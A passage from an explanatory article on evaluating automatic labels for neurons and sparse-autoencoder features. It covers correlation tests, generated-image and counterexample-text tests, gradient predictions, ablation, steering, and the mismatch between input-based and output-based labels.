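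With both methods, the researchers could test a label for $0.72, using two ratings for each of 90 images. They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Testing the 1,000 labels cost $720, and they estimated that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000.

Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, although here it could use only one concept per neuron instead of its usual weighted sum. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16. INVERT, which matches neurons to class labels, scored about 0.12, as did MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models. The researchers suggest that the language models' labels were too specific because the models concentrated on the images that activated each neuron most, while Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations.

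The test gave the winner, Linear Explanations, some advantage, because this version learns its labels from SigLIP's ratings and SigLIP also supplied the test's starting probabilities. When the researchers instead set π to 1% for every image, Linear Explanations still came first for both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was only slightly larger than the standard errors. The study also used the same images to create most of the labels and to test them, which the companion paper advises against. This probably made little difference with 50,000 images and one concept per label.

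All five scores are low, partly because raters make errors and one concept can't fully describe a polysemantic neuron. But even the faulty "dog" label above would have scored 0.46. On this evidence, a typical automatic label for a late-layer neuron in an image classifier is a poor guide to when the neuron activates.

### Making new inputs from the label

A researcher can generate images of the concept instead of looking for it in a dataset, as in the tests of SemanticLens and Contrastive Semantic Projection. *CoSy* (2024) compares the unit's activations on the generated images with those on random photographs. One of its scores, as *LINE* (2026) describes it, is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

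This test would probably expose the problem with the dog unit, since most generated dogs wouldn't activate the unit. But the test has the opposite weakness to rating the top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues show that tests based on generated inputs can't detect labels that are too specific, because the images outside the generated set have no labels. For example, if a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of "a black poodle in the snow" will activate it every time, and that label gets a perfect score. Rating the top examples would catch this mistake, because most of them wouldn't show black poodles, so it makes sense to do both.

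*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, which Ji and colleagues published in March 2026, makes generated images part of the labelling process. The researchers count three stages, but clustering is really a step of its own:

1. Select neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, and take the top 20 images for each.
2. Crop the images to the active region and cluster the crops, so that a neuron with several concepts gets several groups.
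3. For each cluster, use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts from a fixed list. These are the hypotheses.
4. Generate images of each concept and discard the concepts that don't activate the neuron often enough.

The activation rate in the last step is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the original dataset do. One neuron in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels. Images of a "curly dense coat" passed the threshold 98% of the time, but images of "small round beards" did so only 26% of the time, so the second label was probably wrong.

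For a ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. This gap overstates the method's advantage, because the method calculates the average rate over all its hypotheses, discards those below it, and reports the average of the rest. If four labels have rates of 95%, 80%, 40% and 15%, their average is 57.5%. Discarding the two below average raises it to 87.5% without improving any label.

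The result without verification, 73%, is a fairer figure. It is still well above CLIP-Dissect's 58%, so selection and clustering seem to help, though selection also removes neurons that are hard to label. Discarding bad labels is useful too, as long as people report how many they discarded and test the remaining labels on new images.

Generated images also have biases. If a generator nearly always draws snow around a snow shovel, a snow detector will pass the test for "snow shovel". Testing it on images of a snow shovel on a beach would show whether it responds to the shovel or the snow. The generator may also be bad at producing the kind of image the network was trained on. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a network for satellite images, where the generated pictures had visibly different textures and viewpoints from real ones. The activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network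 trained on ordinary scenes. A low rate can therefore result from either a wrong label or unrealistic pictures.

Testing on real images that were not used for labelling avoids this problem. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also uses such images to test whether the feature is active where the labelled concept appears. A segmentation model marks the concept's region, and the score is the overlap between that region and the one where the feature is active.

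*From Activation to Intervention* makes the test harder by choosing pairs of held-out images that the vision model represents similarly but that activate an SAE feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image with the higher activation, so guessing would give 50%. For features of the vision model DINOv3 on bird photographs, it was right 62.8% of the time with a text label and 66.3% with the top-activating examples that the label was based on. Adding the least activating images to those examples raised its accuracy to 73.0%, and also adding reconstructions of images with the feature turned up and down raised it to 74.8%.

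The same language model had written the labels, so they evidently left out something visible in the examples. This is a good reason to store the reference examples next to the label. The reconstructions usually improved the predictions by one or two points, but sometimes made them worse on ImageNet photographs.

### Tests with new text

New text is easier to produce than new images, and a few sentences can be enough to refute a label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined an SAE feature that Neuronpedia, the public database of labels, described as instructions for web development. Texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all. Another feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A baseline method had labelled it "third-person singular verbs", which is wrong but fits the examples because "Hates" is such a verb.

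A more ambitious label needs a more determined attempt to refute it. Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning in language models. They usually compare a model's step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and pick the features that are more active on the solutions. But the solutions also contain many more phrases like "wait" and "let us consider". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the vocabulary in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026).

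They give a reason to expect the latter. Training an SAE penalizes activity, which in a simplified model means subtracting a fixed amount from the strength of every direction and setting anything below that amount to zero. Suppose a reasoning text produces a "wait" signal of strength 1 along one direction, while everything else about the reasoning has a total strength of 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, so that each has a strength of 0.1. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the "wait" signal survives at 0.8 and the rest disappears. Real SAE training is more complicated, as the researchers acknowledge, but the example shows how a feature could represent a frequent word instead of the process that accompanies it.

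The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from web texts. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into web texts without any reasoning, and measured the change with Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation after insertion} - \text{mean activation before}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

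Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This range includes features with small effects (*d* of at least 0.2) and counts the most successful of several ways to insert the words. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8). Even by this stricter standard, inserted vocabulary accounts for many of the supposed reasoning features.

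The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, the model guessed what the feature responds to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was a text without reasoning, which had to activate the feature to at least half its maximum on the original examples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text, which had to keep the meaning but activate the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

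None of the 248 features passed the test for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

This is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning", but weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the standard is very strict. A feature can fail after a handful of counterexamples from a model that is looking for them, and it would help to know how often a well-established feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would pass the same test. The researchers also say that reasoning could be spread over many features. In that case, testing features one at a time wouldn't find it.

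### Testing what a unit does to the output

Suppose two units always have exactly the same activation, but the next layer uses only the second. Activation data can't distinguish them, because they have the same reference examples, the same label and the same correlation with any concept. Switching off each unit in turn may reveal the difference, since only the second can affect the network's answer.

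Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Ordinary inputs show how the output varies across the combinations of activations that occur naturally. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction that never occurs naturally, data from ordinary inputs don't even determine whether the output will rise or fall.

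For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", giving it a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected and ranked 39 features for this kind of task. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example afterwards, but the wider results are consistent with it.

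They compared two ways of predicting what happens when a feature is switched off. A linear probe uses the statistical relationship between the feature's activation and the output. The alternative uses the gradient of the output *F* with respect to the activations *h*:

$$\text{predicted change} = \Delta h \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

Here Δ*h* is the change that the intervention makes to the activations. Across four models, when the intervention had any effect on the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe isn't quite as bad as these figures suggest, because a prediction of no change counted as an error. The probe often predicted no change for features that are never active on the last token, which is the only token it reads.

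Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so it is a quick first check on whether a label correctly describes a feature's effect on the output. It is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers added a feature's direction at five times its highest natural activation, the gradient's prediction was usually off by more than half.

#### Switching off and turning up

A direct test changes the unit, by ablation or steering, and runs the network again. Steering adds the unit's direction to the activations or raises the unit's activation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a unit is necessary for a behaviour on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context.

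Ablation and steering can both mislead. Ablation can miss features that substitute for one another, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) instead steers in both directions to see what a feature promotes and what it suppresses. But the paper acknowledges that steering pushes the model into states that don't occur naturally. If a model talks about dogs only when a unit is pushed far above its normal range, the unit may not have that effect in ordinary use.

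An effect also has to be specific to the labelled concept. Switching off almost any important unit may lower the score for "dog" along with every other score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity in a toy model by dividing the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. If the intended output falls by 0.6 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the ratio is 30, which supports the label. If the others change by 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, which gives the label little support.

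In the same study, one learned direction pointed the opposite way from the concept it matched, so adding it pushed the output down instead of up. The output couldn't go below zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Subtracting the direction as well as adding it would have revealed this easy mistake.

In an example from Ji and colleagues, neuron 39 in a ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced the network's accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. The label "cat eyes" therefore has some support from both what activates the neuron and what the network uses it for.

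#### When the input and the output suggest different labels

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that this kind of agreement is uncommon in language models. The paper gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely the 20 tokens become when the researchers strongly amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

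In Gemma 2, few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Two features show what this means for a label:

| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" (layer 8) | 0.82 | 0.000005 | None at first, then "school" over and over |
| "hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |

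"Primary" is a good label for what activates the first feature, but steering with that feature would not make the model write about primary colours. For the second feature, "hair" describes the output well, but an annotator who looked only at the top-activating tokens would probably never have thought of it. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering work two to three times better.

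Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2, using only labels that had passed their tests on inputs and outputs. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-based label was a broader version of the input-based one, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the two labels had no clear connection.

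A unit may also have no single effect to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature changed the scores in the same way each time for only a few features.

The results depended on the features' function. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had related effects in different contexts, though these effects rarely amounted to one consistent change. Features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had effects that varied widely, as one would expect, since a feature that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "window" in another.

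The words that such a feature promotes in any one prompt would make a bad label. "Copies the word that followed last time" is a better candidate. We can test it by changing the earlier word from "apple" to "window" and switching the feature off in both versions of the prompt. If the label is right, this should weaken the model's preference for "apple" in the first version and for "window" in the second.
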